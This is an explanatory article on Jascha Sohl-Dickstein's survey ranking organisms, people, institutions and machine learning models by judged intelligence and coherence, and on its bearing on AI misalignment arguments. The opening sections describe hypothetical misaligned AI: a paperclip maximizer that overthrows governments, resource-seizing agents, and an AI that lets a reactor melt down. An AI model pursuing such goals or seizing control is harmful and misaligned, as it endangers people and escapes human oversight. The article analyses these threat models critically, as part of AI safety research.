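# Surveys that rank humans, animals, organizations and AI by intelligence and coherence

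## The question the survey was meant to answer

In March 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a survey in which eleven researchers sorted the same 60 entities (organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models). Five researchers sorted them by intelligence and six by coherence, which is roughly how consistently an entity's behavior serves one set of goals. The more intelligent the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it.

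Sohl-Dickstein, then a senior research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, described the survey in a blog post about the dangers of advanced AI. According to a well-known argument, a very intelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal could destroy humanity. He thought this argument depended on the assumption that a machine much smarter than people would also be much more single-minded, and he wanted evidence on whether the two traits go together.

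### The argument about AI risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers did not intend. In the usual example, the owner of a paperclip company tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that it can make the most by overthrowing governments and covering the Earth with factories. The owner did not want this, but the goal he gave the AI left out everything else that people care about.

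Sohl-Dickstein sets out the general argument in four steps:

1. By enlarging and improving AI models, developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by the developers or by the models themselves, will produce superintelligent machines, much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
3. Superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their makers programmed or trained into them.
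4. If that goal departs even slightly from human values, the outcome will be disastrous, because a powerful enough machine will find that seizing control and resources is a useful intermediate step toward almost any goal.

Most goals have nothing to do with conquest, but even harmless ones can come into conflict, so the fourth step is less of a leap than it may look. Katja Grace (2022) gives a small example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the energy before the other does.

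The two people in her example are rivals only because each will use every resource that helps. The formal version of such an agent is a utility maximizer. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses a game-playing machine to explain why an agent needs one. If its owners want the machine to play both chess and checkers, it must decide at each moment which to play, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. An agent maximizes the function if it always does what it believes will bring the highest number.

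Grace points out that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so people and machines can at best approximate it. She also argues that a system can have a real tendency to bring about some outcome and still pass up most of its opportunities to do so. Such a machine might run a household or make a company profitable for years without ever trying to control the world's energy supply. The disaster in step 4 therefore depends on how closely the machine resembles a maximizer, which greater intelligence does not obviously determine.

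### The assumption in step 3

Sohl-Dickstein says the untested assumption is in the third step. A superintelligent machine could presumably find very good plans, but to be extremely effective at achieving a goal, it would also have to keep that goal fixed, choose actions that serve it, and avoid undoing its own work. He calls an extreme degree of this supercoherence, which he defines as behavior much more coherent than that of any human or human institution.

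He defined intelligence for his raters as capability, regardless of how effectively the entity uses it. Coherence is how well the entity's behavior fits a single fixed utility function, or at least a self-consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermines itself. A gifted scientist who starts a new project every month and sabotages the last one would be very intelligent by this definition but not very coherent.

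Treating intelligence and coherence as separate traits distinguishes two ways an AI can go wrong. It can consistently pursue the wrong goal, as in the paperclip story, or it can fail to pursue any goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), a later study that Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, illustrates the second case with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. People could die in either case, but the distracted AI has no plan that human resistance would obstruct. Sohl-Dickstein compares the danger from such systems to industrial accidents or misinformation, and he associates the threat to humanity's existence with AIs that consistently pursue the wrong goal.

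He draws the possibilities as a square, with intelligence along one side and coherence along the other, and names a machine for each corner. A thermostat represents low intelligence with extreme coherence, because it does very little but always works toward the same temperature. (Grace, who asks how closely a system resembles a utility maximizer, puts the thermostat at the opposite end of her scale.) The upper right corner is for machines that are both extremely intelligent and extremely coherent, and he says that most work on misalignment places any superintelligent AI there. He guesses instead that machines will move away from that corner as they become more intelligent.

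Some readers objected to the word "assumption". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* complained that other writers had argued at length for the supposed assumption, and denied that most work on AI risk expects AI to be less of a mess than people are. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub likewise doubted that most alignment researchers would recognize the assumption as theirs. The objection has some support in the literature. Omohundro had claimed in his talk fifteen years earlier that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. According to related "coherence arguments", an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to resolve the conflicts, so a capable agent should become more coherent over time.

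These arguments show that there is pressure toward coherence, but not how strong it is. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences run in a circle. The agent notices that it treats oranges as sometimes better and sometimes worse than pears, and fixes the clash by valuing the two equally, but the circle remains. She suspects such useless repairs are rarer than useful ones, but says she does not know. The link between intelligence and coherence therefore seems to be a conjecture that people had defended by reasoning but hardly measured, which leaves room for an experiment.

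### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein restated his doubt as a falsifiable claim: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He called it the hot mess theory of intelligence, after the informal term for an extremely disorganized person.

He had two informal grounds for it. The first was that humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals, change them over time and constantly sabotage themselves. He added that it wasn't clear that smarter people behave more consistently than others. The second was the behavior of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as of early 2023. When one of them did something unexpected, the behavior was almost always ill-conceived rather than aimed at some other definite goal, and it often changed if the user altered a detail of the wording or the software drew different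 random numbers while producing the answer.

Neither observation establishes the hypothesis. Humans are incoherent, but the hypothesis requires that they be less coherent than animals such as crows or beetles. The language models of early 2023 were erratic, but that may have been because they were not yet very capable, in which case more capable models would be less erratic. Identifying a trend requires estimates of coherence for entities at many levels of intelligence.

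Both observations reflect a more general idea that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and that requiring everything a system does to serve one goal constrains its behavior very strongly. Sohl-Dickstein expects this constraint to become harder to meet as a system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex.

In a footnote, he answers the objection that machine learning models should be coherent because, unlike people, they are trained to optimize a definite objective. He points out that people use finished models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Language models, for example, first learn to predict text, but almost nobody uses them for that. He adds that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the objective usually isn't fixed even during training, because the system learns partly from out-of-date records of its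 own behavior and partly from other models that are also changing. This answers the objection but gives no reason to think that coherence falls as intelligence rises, so he still needed data for that.

### Why he asked for opinions

Nobody had an accepted way to measure intelligence or coherence, and for intelligence the problem was an old one. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and reported that no standard one existed. One of the definitions, by the psychologist Edwin Boring, is that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Others mention abstract thinking, adaptation to the environment, or the capacity to acquire capacity.

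Legg and Hutter see strong similarities among the varied definitions of intelligence and settle on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, incoherence lowers intelligence, because an agent that keeps defeating its own purposes achieves fewer of its goals. Sohl-Dickstein tried to keep intelligence and coherence separate by asking raters to judge capability alone, but a rater who thinks of intelligence as Legg and Hutter do might find that instruction hard to follow.

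He listed rough stand-ins for intelligence: IQ for people, brain size relative to body size for animals, and the number of parameters or amount of training computation for machine learning models. Each covers only one kind of entity, and there is no way to convert an IQ score and a parameter count to the same scale. He had no similar stand-ins for coherence, and thought that finding good measures of it would be a major research project in itself.

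So he asked people. He argues that the case for AI risk, which runs from superintelligence to relentless pursuit of a goal to disaster, is also made in ordinary language and relies on the same loose concepts. If its proponents may use "intelligent" and "goal" as people commonly understand them, then it is reasonable to consult that common understanding. His doctorate in computational neuroscience also led him to prefer a crude experiment to none. He remembers the field as full of clever, mutually contradictory theories of the brain that persisted because the available recordings, from a handful of neurons at a time, could not refute any of them. He feared that speculation about AI was in the same position.

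The justification is only partial. Step 3 is a prediction about how machines will behave, and their behavior does not depend on what people associate with the word "intelligent". One commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore insisted that the inverse correlation was between ratings of intelligence and ratings of coherence. Informed opinion can still be evidence about the traits themselves, just as the opinions of experienced judges can be evidence about the quality of wines. How good the evidence is depends on whether the judges know the subject and whether they understand the question in the same way.

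### Mean rank and rank correlation

The raters put the entities in order, and Sohl-Dickstein averaged the positions that each entity received. If three raters place an entity 20th, 23rd and 29th for intelligence, its mean rank is 24. Each entity has two mean ranks, one from the five people who judged intelligence and one from the six who judged coherence.

A rank correlation expresses in one number how far two orderings of the same items agree. It runs from 1, when the orderings are identical, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that an item's place in one ordering says little about its place in the other. Suppose there are only five entities, and rank 1 means most intelligent or most coherent:

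| Entity | Intelligence rank | Coherence rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38. For n entities without ties, the usual formula (Spearman's) multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), and subtracts the result from 1. With n = 5 the divisor is 5 × 24 = 120, and the correlation is

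1 − 6(38)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 1.9 = −0.9.

If B and C had swapped places in the coherence ranking, the squared rank differences would have added up to 40 and the correlation would have been exactly −1. A correlation of −0.9 therefore means that one ranking is the reverse of the other except for one neighboring pair.

The same calculation can compare two attributes, as here, or two raters' judgments of the same attribute. Sohl-Dickstein used it the second way, to check whether his raters agreed with one another. The calculation uses only the order of the items. If A were vastly more intelligent than B, and B only slightly more intelligent than C, the ranks would still be 1, 2 and 3, and the correlation would still be −0.9.

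## How the survey was run

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 colleagues by email or chat to produce his two rankings. Four of them wrote the lists of things to rank, and the raters then sorted the combined list.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | List well-known machine learning models of diverse capability |
| 2 | List diverse non-human organisms |
| 3 | List well-known people of diverse intelligence |
| 4 | List diverse human institutions, such as corporations, governments and non-profits |
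| 5–9 | Sort all 60 entities by intelligence |
| 10–15 | Sort all 60 entities by coherence |

Fourteen people filled 15 roles because the person who listed the organisms also sorted by intelligence. This overlap is probably harmless. The person may already have had a rough order in mind for the organisms, but they were only one of five intelligence raters and had no part in the coherence ranking.

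Later accounts differ on how many people took part. Hägele and colleagues, who restate the design in an appendix to their 2026 paper, give 15 subjects. They repeat the numbering of the roles but don't mention that one person had two of them, so they seem to have counted roles as people. Fourteen is the better figure, because Sohl-Dickstein thanks 13 participants by name and one who stayed anonymous. Jakub also gives 14 in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The difference doesn't affect the results, because there are 11 raters under either count and none of them sorted by both attributes.

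### The raters

Sohl-Dickstein hoped his participants were unusually well qualified. All had a PhD or were working toward one, and all knew modern machine learning models. They had done research in neuroscience, in machine learning or, most commonly, in both. He expected them to take care over the task because they had volunteered and knew him personally.

Other writers describe the same people very differently. In their 2026 summary, Hägele and colleagues call them experts. Jakub calls them friends, and a commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* considered them more or less random people. "Random" seems unfair, since a researcher in this field probably knows better than most people what an image classifier can do. But "experts" needs qualifying too. Sohl-Dickstein said his raters had expertise in machine learning models and biological intelligence, but he didn't say they knew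 much about corporations or governments, which made up one of the four lists. He also warned that the group was small, with homogeneous backgrounds, and called the survey a pilot experiment.

### The lists

He asked for well-known models with a range of capability and well-known people with a range of intelligence. He presumably wanted them to be well known so that every rater would recognize them. He asked only for diversity in the organisms and institutions. None of the four requests mentioned coherence, so how widely it varied within a list depended on what the list's writer happened to think of.

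Commenters in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* mention several of the entities in the survey. The organisms included the ant, the sloth and the oak tree, and the institutions included the US Congress. The machine learning models included the language model GPT-3; AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go; and a linear CIFAR-10 classifier, one of the simplest kinds of image-recognition system, which sorts tiny photographs into ten categories.

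Sohl-Dickstein promised the raters not to name the people they ranked, partly to encourage honest answers. Each person is an anonymous point in his graphs, although he reveals that one of them is Elon Musk. Readers therefore can't judge whether a particular person's position looks sensible, as they can for the oak tree.

The list of people also covers a narrower range of intelligence than he had intended. The person who wrote it was uncomfortable naming anyone whom others regard as unusually stupid, so it includes only people of median to high judged intelligence. A narrow range usually weakens any correlation within it.

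The same writer included some fictional characters. Before anyone sorted the list, Sohl-Dickstein and the writer agreed to analyze these characters separately, because traits that go together in real people may not go together in fictional ones. For example, a novelist can make a genius devote her life to one act of revenge, whether or not real geniuses behave that way.

The rankings of the characters were too noisy to interpret and did not show the clear but unrealistic pattern he had feared. Some raters placed the characters among real people, some placed them with organizations, and some gave them the lowest possible intelligence. He left them out of the published results. He had already decided to treat them separately, so their effect on his hypothesis could not influence whether he included them. He calls this pre-registration, although he made the agreement privately with a single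 participant.

How the raters treated the characters also shows that careful people can read the same short question very differently. When asked how intelligent a fictional detective is, one person may think of the cases the detective solves, while another may answer that someone who doesn't exist has no intelligence.

### The two questions

The intelligence question was how intelligent the entity is, with a note that this meant capability and was "explicitly not about competence". A government department with brilliant staff should therefore rank high even if it never finishes its projects.

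Without this note, raters might have ranked entities as less intelligent for wasting their abilities. Disorganized entities would then have ranked lower on both intelligence and coherence, making the two rankings more alike. But the distinction between having abilities and using them well is easier to apply to a person than to an oak tree, because people rarely speak of a tree wasting its talents.

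The coherence question was longer. Sohl-Dickstein told the raters that it was one question, which he would phrase in several ways to reduce the ambiguity. It had three parts:

1. How well can one explain the entity's behavior as an attempt to optimize a "single fixed utility function"?
2. How well does its behavior fit a coherent and self-consistent set of goals?
3. To what degree is the entity not a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

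The first part requires the entity to keep to one utility function throughout. The second allows several goals, as long as they are consistent with one another. The third doesn't mention goals and concerns only whether the entity undermines itself.

The three parts may not always measure the same thing. A town council that builds a cycle path every spring and digs it up every autumn would do badly on all three. A retired teacher who gardens, sings in a choir and looks after her grandchildren does not undermine her own goals, and those goals hardly conflict, but a rater might struggle to name the one quantity she is maximizing. Each rater had to combine the three answers into a single position on the list, without instructions for weighing them.

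Raters judging machine learning models were also told to consider a model's behavior on downstream tasks, the tasks people use the finished model for, and not its behavior during training. Training has a definite objective, so a rater who considered it might have put every model near the top for coherence.

The question had no similar note about what counts as the behavior of an organism or an institution. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter doubted that a single ant is coherent, because ants depend heavily on their colonies and can walk in circles when a chemical trail is misplaced. A rater who pictured a whole colony might have placed "ant" much higher than one who pictured a single lost ant.

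Another commenter in the same discussion noticed that the spreadsheet Sohl-Dickstein had published had one sheet for "intelligence" responses and another for "alignment" responses. Alignment usually means how well an AI's goals match what people want, but the commenter mostly trusted that the raters had received the coherence question. The template text Sohl-Dickstein released supports this, since it contains the three-part question above and nothing about human values.

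In the 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues reverse the coherence ranks, so that the least coherent entity comes first, and rename the result error-incoherence. Reversing one ranking changes the sign of a rank correlation but not its size. The new name is confusing because elsewhere in the paper error-incoherence means the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, which the survey's raters did not judge.

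### Instructions to the raters

Each rater received one of the two questions, the list of entities and a short message from Sohl-Dickstein. He asked them to sort the creatures, models, humans and organizations from low to high and paste the sorted list into a reply. He told them not to overthink it, and to put an entity somewhere and move on if they weren't sure where it belonged. He warned that they would have to "compare incomparables" and make many impossible choices. He also promised not to connect anyone's name with their ratings.

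A complete ranking of 60 entities determines which one ranks higher in each of the 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. One pair is the ant and the sloth. Another is ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and CLIP, a later model that matches images with text. A commenter in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought it absurd to ask which of two such entities is the more consistent agent, and said that no one surveyed could know what a ResNet-18 wants.

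A sorted list also can't record a tie or a "don't know", so a guess looks the same as a considered judgment. Averaging over five or six raters reduces the noise from guesses but doesn't remove it. But quick answers were not obviously worse for his purpose, because he wanted to know how people ordinarily understand intelligence and coherence. A rater who deliberated for days might have applied a private theory of what the words ought to mean.

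### Safeguards against bias

Sohl-Dickstein designed the survey with Asako Miyakawa, whom he credits for all of its good controls. The controls were meant to limit the influence of anyone's beliefs about AI risk, including his own.

He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. People who know what an experimenter hopes to find may lean toward it, perhaps especially when he is a friend. A coherence rater who knew the debate about AI risk could have guessed the general subject from the phrase "utility function", but couldn't have learned from the question that other people were ranking the same entities by intelligence. He also asked the raters not to share their question with anyone for the time being, which was sensible because they might well have known one another.

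He used the entities that participants had suggested. If he had chosen all 60 himself, he might have unintentionally picked ones that fit his hypothesis, such as simple, single-minded animals and brilliant but chaotic companies. He still chose the four categories and wrote the request for each list.

He also shuffled the list for each rater. He had told raters to put doubtful entities anywhere, so some probably stayed close to where they started. If everyone had begun with the same order, these entities would have ended up in similar places, and the raters would have seemed to agree more than they did. They would also have had similar positions in the intelligence and coherence rankings, which would have pushed the correlation in a positive direction, against his hypothesis. Because each rater got a different random order, these entities only add noise.

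Finally, each rater judged only one attribute, so no one could adjust one ranking to match the other. Someone who had just ranked 60 entities by intelligence would probably have wondered how coherence was related to it, and might have arranged the second list to fit a theory, for example that clever people are disorganized. A coherence rater who already believed this could still have ranked the entities that way.

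## What the rankings showed

Sohl-Dickstein plotted living creatures, human organizations and machine learning models separately. In each group, raters tended to judge the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. When he plotted all 60 entities together, some categories ranked much lower in coherence than others at the same level of judged intelligence.

Each entity is one point on these plots, positioned by its two mean ranks. Sohl-Dickstein also drew error bars showing the standard error of the mean, which estimates how much an average would vary if other, similar raters did the same task. In the earlier example, three raters placed an entity 20th, 23rd and 29th, for a mean rank of 24. The standard deviation of those ranks is about 4.6, and dividing it by the square root of the number of raters (3) gives a standard error of about 2.6. If all three raters had placed the entity 24th,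 the standard error would be zero.

He describes the trends in words and graphs but gives no correlation coefficients. Hägele and colleagues plot the same rankings again in a 2026 paper, also without coefficients, and call the trend consistent across all three categories. They recruited no new raters, so their paper isn't a second confirmation. One reader's summary describes the correlation as strong for living creatures and machine learning models and moderate for organizations, but it gives no numbers either.

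### Living creatures

The first plot combines two of the four lists, the non-human organisms and the well-known people. The oak tree and the ant rank toward the bottom for intelligence, and people rank among the least coherent creatures. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's original impression that humans are both the smartest creatures on the planet and a mess.

But the difference between people and other organisms could by itself produce much of the trend. Suppose raters judged every person more intelligent and less coherent than every other organism. The plot would then slope downward even if intelligence and coherence were unrelated within each group.

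Sohl-Dickstein didn't publish a plot of the people alone. A reader who looked at their rankings separately thought they gave the hypothesis little support. The reader gave no coefficient, and admitted to a prior belief that very intelligent AIs would be coherent, which made it hard to approach the survey neutrally.

If there is no trend among the people, the reason may be that the list covers a narrow range of judged intelligence, in which case a more varied list of people might reveal the expected decline. The reader preferred another explanation, that the relationship between intelligence and coherence changes toward the upper end of the human range. The trend from oak trees to people would then be a poor guide to anything smarter than people, including any such AI.

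### Organizations

The US Congress ranked as one of the least coherent organizations. This makes sense because its members belong to rival parties with conflicting goals, and a new majority often tries to undo what the previous one did.

An organization's intelligence is harder to picture than an animal's. A bank may employ thousands of clever people and still make foolish decisions, so one rater might judge it by its staff and another by the decisions it could make if its departments cooperated. Such differences would add noise to the ranking, which could be one reason the correlation looked weaker for organizations than for the other two categories.

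### Machine learning models

In the caption, Sohl-Dickstein calls the machine learning models "present day", meaning well known by March 2023. They ranged from the linear CIFAR-10 classifier, through networks such as ResNet-18 and CLIP, to AlphaGo and GPT-3. Even within this category, the raters had to compare a program that plays a board game with one that labels photographs and another that writes text.

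Going by one commenter's examples, AlphaGo ranked as less coherent than the linear CIFAR-10 classifier. This fits the hypothesis, since AlphaGo is much more capable. But it is surprising if coherence means fitting a single fixed utility function, because AlphaGo chooses its moves to win at Go, and it is hard to think of a machine whose behavior fits one goal better. The classifier just assigns each picture to a category. Its higher coherence rank makes more sense if some raters gave it credit for being simple and predictable.

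### Why points move between the plots

Sohl-Dickstein ranked each entity only against others in its category for the single-category plots, and against the full list of 60 for the joint plot. He notes in a footnote that this changes the geometric relationship between the points.

The effect can be large. Suppose two raters rank models A, B and C by intelligence, counting up from the least intelligent entity:

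| Model | Rater 1, all entities | Rater 2, all entities | Mean | Rater 1, models only | Rater 2, models only | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 | 16.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 40 | 41 | 40.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B are tied when the raters' lists contain only models, but they are 12 places apart in the full list because the second rater put 24 entities that aren't models between B and A. With more raters, two models can change order between the plots.

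The reader who separated out the people also doubted that re-ranking was a good analysis, because the raters had sorted all 60 entities together rather than one category at a time. But re-ranking keeps the order in which each rater placed the models and discards only the gaps between them, which depend on what else was in the list. If the person who listed the organisms had named ten more insects, two models on either side of the insects would have moved ten places further apart, even though no rater had changed their mind about either model. Sohl-Dickstein himself says that a rank in a sorted list is hard to interpret because it depends on the list.

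Re-ranking also removes disagreements about how whole categories compare. If one rater thinks every organization is smarter than every person, and another thinks the reverse, they can still rank the organizations in the same order. The single-category plots are therefore probably the better evidence on whether judged coherence falls as judged intelligence rises among similar things.

### All 60 entities together

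In the joint plot, coherence still falls as intelligence rises within each category, but the categories are offset from one another. The largest offset that Sohl-Dickstein describes is between machine learning models and living creatures. The models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. They ranked as roughly as incoherent as humans, but far less intelligent.

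Offsets like this can hide a trend, or even reverse it, when someone calculates a single correlation for the whole list. Suppose there are only three models and three organizations, with 1 as the lowest rank for both attributes:

| Entity | Intelligence rank | Coherence rank |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Organization 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Organization 2 | 5 | 5 |
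| Organization 3 | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation between intelligence and coherence is −1 among the models and also among the organizations. For all six entities together, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 6(16)/(6 × 35), or about 0.54. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that smarter entities are judged more coherent.

These ranks are invented, but they show that a decline within each category doesn't imply an equally clear decline across the whole list. Sohl-Dickstein reports a consistent decline within each category, but says only that the relationship becomes "more nuanced" when the categories are combined.

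He suggests that evolution may explain why living creatures ranked as more coherent than models. A larger brain needs more food, so greater intelligence will persist only if the animal uses it to survive and reproduce. AI models face no similar pressure to use their abilities consistently. He thinks selection might also make institutions more coherent, and proposes checking whether longer-lived ones are more coherent than others of equal intelligence.

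In a footnote, he warns against taking the evolutionary explanation too far, because evolution doesn't optimize a fixed objective and doesn't necessarily select for coherence. For example, a male fiddler crab's huge claw may help it attract more mates than its rivals while making the species as a whole less fit. He also cites peacocks' tails and the horns of Japanese rhinoceros beetles.

The wording of the coherence question may also have contributed to the offset, because it specified which behavior to consider for models but not for animals. A rater could have judged the models on unfamiliar tasks, where they often fail, but judged a sloth on how it behaves in trees, where it is well adapted.

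He suggests that corporations may really be smarter or more coherent than individual people. An organization's rules about who decides what might direct many people toward a more consistent goal than any of them would pursue alone. If so, he says, developers of large AI systems might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

Sohl-Dickstein is not confident in any of these comparisons, because ranking qualitatively different things is even harder than ranking things of one kind. At least one rater told him they had ranked every organization as more intelligent than every person, because organizations are made of people and the rater didn't know how else to compare the two. He doesn't believe this rule holds in general, and quotes the novelist Terry Pratchett's joke that a mob's IQ is that of its stupidest member divided by the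 number of people in the mob.

With only five intelligence raters, one person's rule can noticeably move the averages. If the rule led this rater to place a charity 20 positions higher, the charity's mean rank would rise by four. If it raised most organizations in this way, it would shift them relative to people for reasons unrelated to any particular organization.

### GPT-3 and the oak tree

The reader who separated out the people also reported that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. The reader found this wild and thought most people who use AI would disagree. GPT-3 can write a passable essay, while an oak tree cannot do anything people would ordinarily call thinking.

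The raters all knew modern machine learning, so ignorance of what GPT-3 could do is unlikely to explain its rank. The question was about capability but did not specify which capabilities mattered. Some raters may have counted an organism's ability to keep itself alive for centuries. Others may have thought that a language model only imitates intelligence, in which case an impressive essay would not raise its rank.

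This affects the joint plot more than the single-category one. If the raters underrated GPT-3 relative to trees, they may still have ranked it correctly relative to AlphaGo and ResNet-18. But the offset between models and living creatures depends on how the two categories compare in intelligence. If the raters placed all the models too low, correcting that would put them beside more intelligent creatures, which ranked as less coherent, and the difference in coherence would shrink.

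According to the same reader, the joint plot seems to show every model below every other entity in mean intelligence rank, including the ant and the oak tree. If so, models and living creatures don't overlap in judged intelligence, although Sohl-Dickstein's comparison of the two at the same judged intelligence suggests that they do. The comparison could then be made only by extending the trend for living creatures below the least intelligent of them, and the size of the offset would depend on how that line was drawn.

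### How far the raters agreed

Sohl-Dickstein also calculated the rank correlation between each pair of raters' lists. The five intelligence raters produced relatively similar rankings, even when comparing entities from different categories. The six coherence raters produced rankings that often differed widely.

The raters roughly agreed on which things are more intelligent, even though researchers have proposed some 70 definitions of intelligence. This suggests that people can compare intelligence without agreeing on what it is. But the raters had similar backgrounds, so they may have shared the same mistakes.

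Raters who agree overall on the list can still disagree sharply about particular entities. Five raters reportedly split two against three on how GPT-3 compares with the oak tree, so only four of the ten pairs of raters agreed on that comparison. Such splits have little effect on a correlation across 60 entities if the raters agree on most other comparisons, such as whether a person is more intelligent than an ant.

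Disagreement about coherence could come from the three-part question. A rater who focused on whether an entity undermines itself might rank the oak tree near the top, while one who looked for goals and decided that a tree has none might rank it near the bottom.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks the main result holds despite this disagreement, because the error bars are smaller than the trends in his plots. However, each coherence average comes from only six lists. He also says the disagreement should make people suspicious about what the coherence question measured, since raters may have interpreted it differently.

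## What eleven raters and sixty entities can establish

One reader argued that the survey shouldn't change anyone's mind much, whatever its results. Five or six people had ranked things using vague definitions, and the reader didn't expect this to give strong evidence for any conclusion. Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded part of this, calling the results of his pilot experiment "suggestive rather than definitive". He proposed follow-ups with more varied raters and entities, in which the researchers would commit to their hypotheses and statistical tests beforehand.

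The survey had only eleven raters, they disagreed about coherence, and the 60 entities were not a random sample. The small number of raters and their disagreement make the average ratings less precise, but adding raters would reduce both effects. It would not correct for an unrepresentative list of entities, which can produce a correlation even if every rater is right about every entity.

### Few raters

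Sohl-Dickstein would have needed about 24 people to rate coherence, four times as many as he had, to halve his error bars, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters.

Six raters are still enough to distinguish a shared opinion from guesswork. If a rater places an entity at random in a list of 60, its position has a standard deviation of about 17, so the mean of six random positions has a standard error of about 7. If all six raters had sorted the list at random, roughly two-thirds of the mean ranks would fall between 23 and 38. A much wider spread shows that the raters agreed to some extent.

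With so few raters, though, the standard error is only a rough estimate, so a 95% range must be wider than the usual two or so standard errors on either side of the average. With six raters it extends about 2.6 standard errors each way, and with five about 2.8. This matters most when comparing two entities with similar ranks. It matters less for a trend across a whole category, because the errors in the ranks of many entities partly cancel.

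Differences between raters cancel out less when one rater's habits affect many entities at once, as with the rater who put every organization above every person. Similarly, a coherence rater who decided that machines have no goals could have moved every model toward the bottom. The error bars show the uncertainty about each entity separately, so a reader can't tell from them how much of a trend depends on one rater.

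A better check would be to correlate each of the six coherence raters' lists with the average intelligence ranking. If the coherence lists were unrelated to intelligence, each correlation would be about equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would be negative by chance only once in 64 times. If two of the six were positive, the trend would look much more like the opinion of particular people. Sohl-Dickstein released the anonymized rankings and his analysis code, so anyone can run this check.

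### Disagreement between raters

The coherence raters disagreed widely, while the intelligence raters ranked the entities fairly similarly. To see how disagreement affects the result, suppose each rater's list combines an ordering that all the raters share with that rater's own random noise. The average correlation between two raters' lists, r, is then the share of the variation in a single list that comes from the shared ordering, and the remaining 1 − r comes from noise.

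Averaging k lists leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from the common part, is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The following figures are illustrations, not the survey's own. Suppose the correlation between two raters averages 0.2 for coherence and 0.7 for intelligence:

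- Six coherence raters: 6(0.2) / (1 + 5(0.2)) = 1.2/2 = 0.60
- Five intelligence raters: 5(0.7) / (1 + 4(0.7)) = 3.5/3.8 = 0.92

The average of six lists that disagree is much more reliable than any one of them, but still rather noisy. Raising the reliability of the coherence ranking to 0.9 would take 36 raters.

Noise in either ranking pulls the correlation between them toward zero, an effect called attenuation. The correlation in the survey would be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.60 for coherence and 0.92 for intelligence, that multiplier is √(0.60 × 0.92), or about 0.74. The true correlation here is only the one that would appear after averaging an unlimited number of similar raters. The table shows how the survey's correlation changes with agreement about coherence, assuming a true correlation of −0.8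 and a reliability of 0.92 for the intelligence ranking.

| Average agreement between coherence raters | Reliability of six averaged lists | Correlation in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.69 |

The reader who thought the survey should change few minds called the raters' poor agreement about coherence a big deal. This disagreement is a good reason to doubt that they were all answering the same question. But if their differences were independent noise, that noise would have weakened the downward trend, and the raters' shared opinions would be more strongly related than the plots suggest.

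A negative correlation can also arise by chance. If a category has 15 entities and the two rankings are unrelated, the rank correlation will average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a value of −0.3 would be unremarkable and −0.6 would be rare. Even if the rankings are unrelated in all three categories, all three correlations will be negative one time in eight, so the direction alone isn't decisive. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the correlations are large, as one reader's summary suggested they were.

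All this assumes that the noise in one ranking is independent of the noise in the other. Having separate raters for the two questions makes that more plausible, because one person's dislike of banks can't lower every bank in one ranking and raise them in the other.

### Mistakes the raters share

Separate groups of raters can still make related mistakes if they think alike. Suppose the coherence raters ranked an entity lower the more of its blunders they remembered. Governments and famous people would rank low because newspapers report their blunders, and an oak tree would rank higher because it has no reported blunders to remember. If the intelligence raters put governments and famous people near the top, the two rankings would be inversely related even if governments and oak trees were equally coherent.

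A mistake that all the raters share would not show up in the error bars, which reflect only differences between raters. Six hundred raters with the same habit would make the error bars much smaller but would not correct the mistake.

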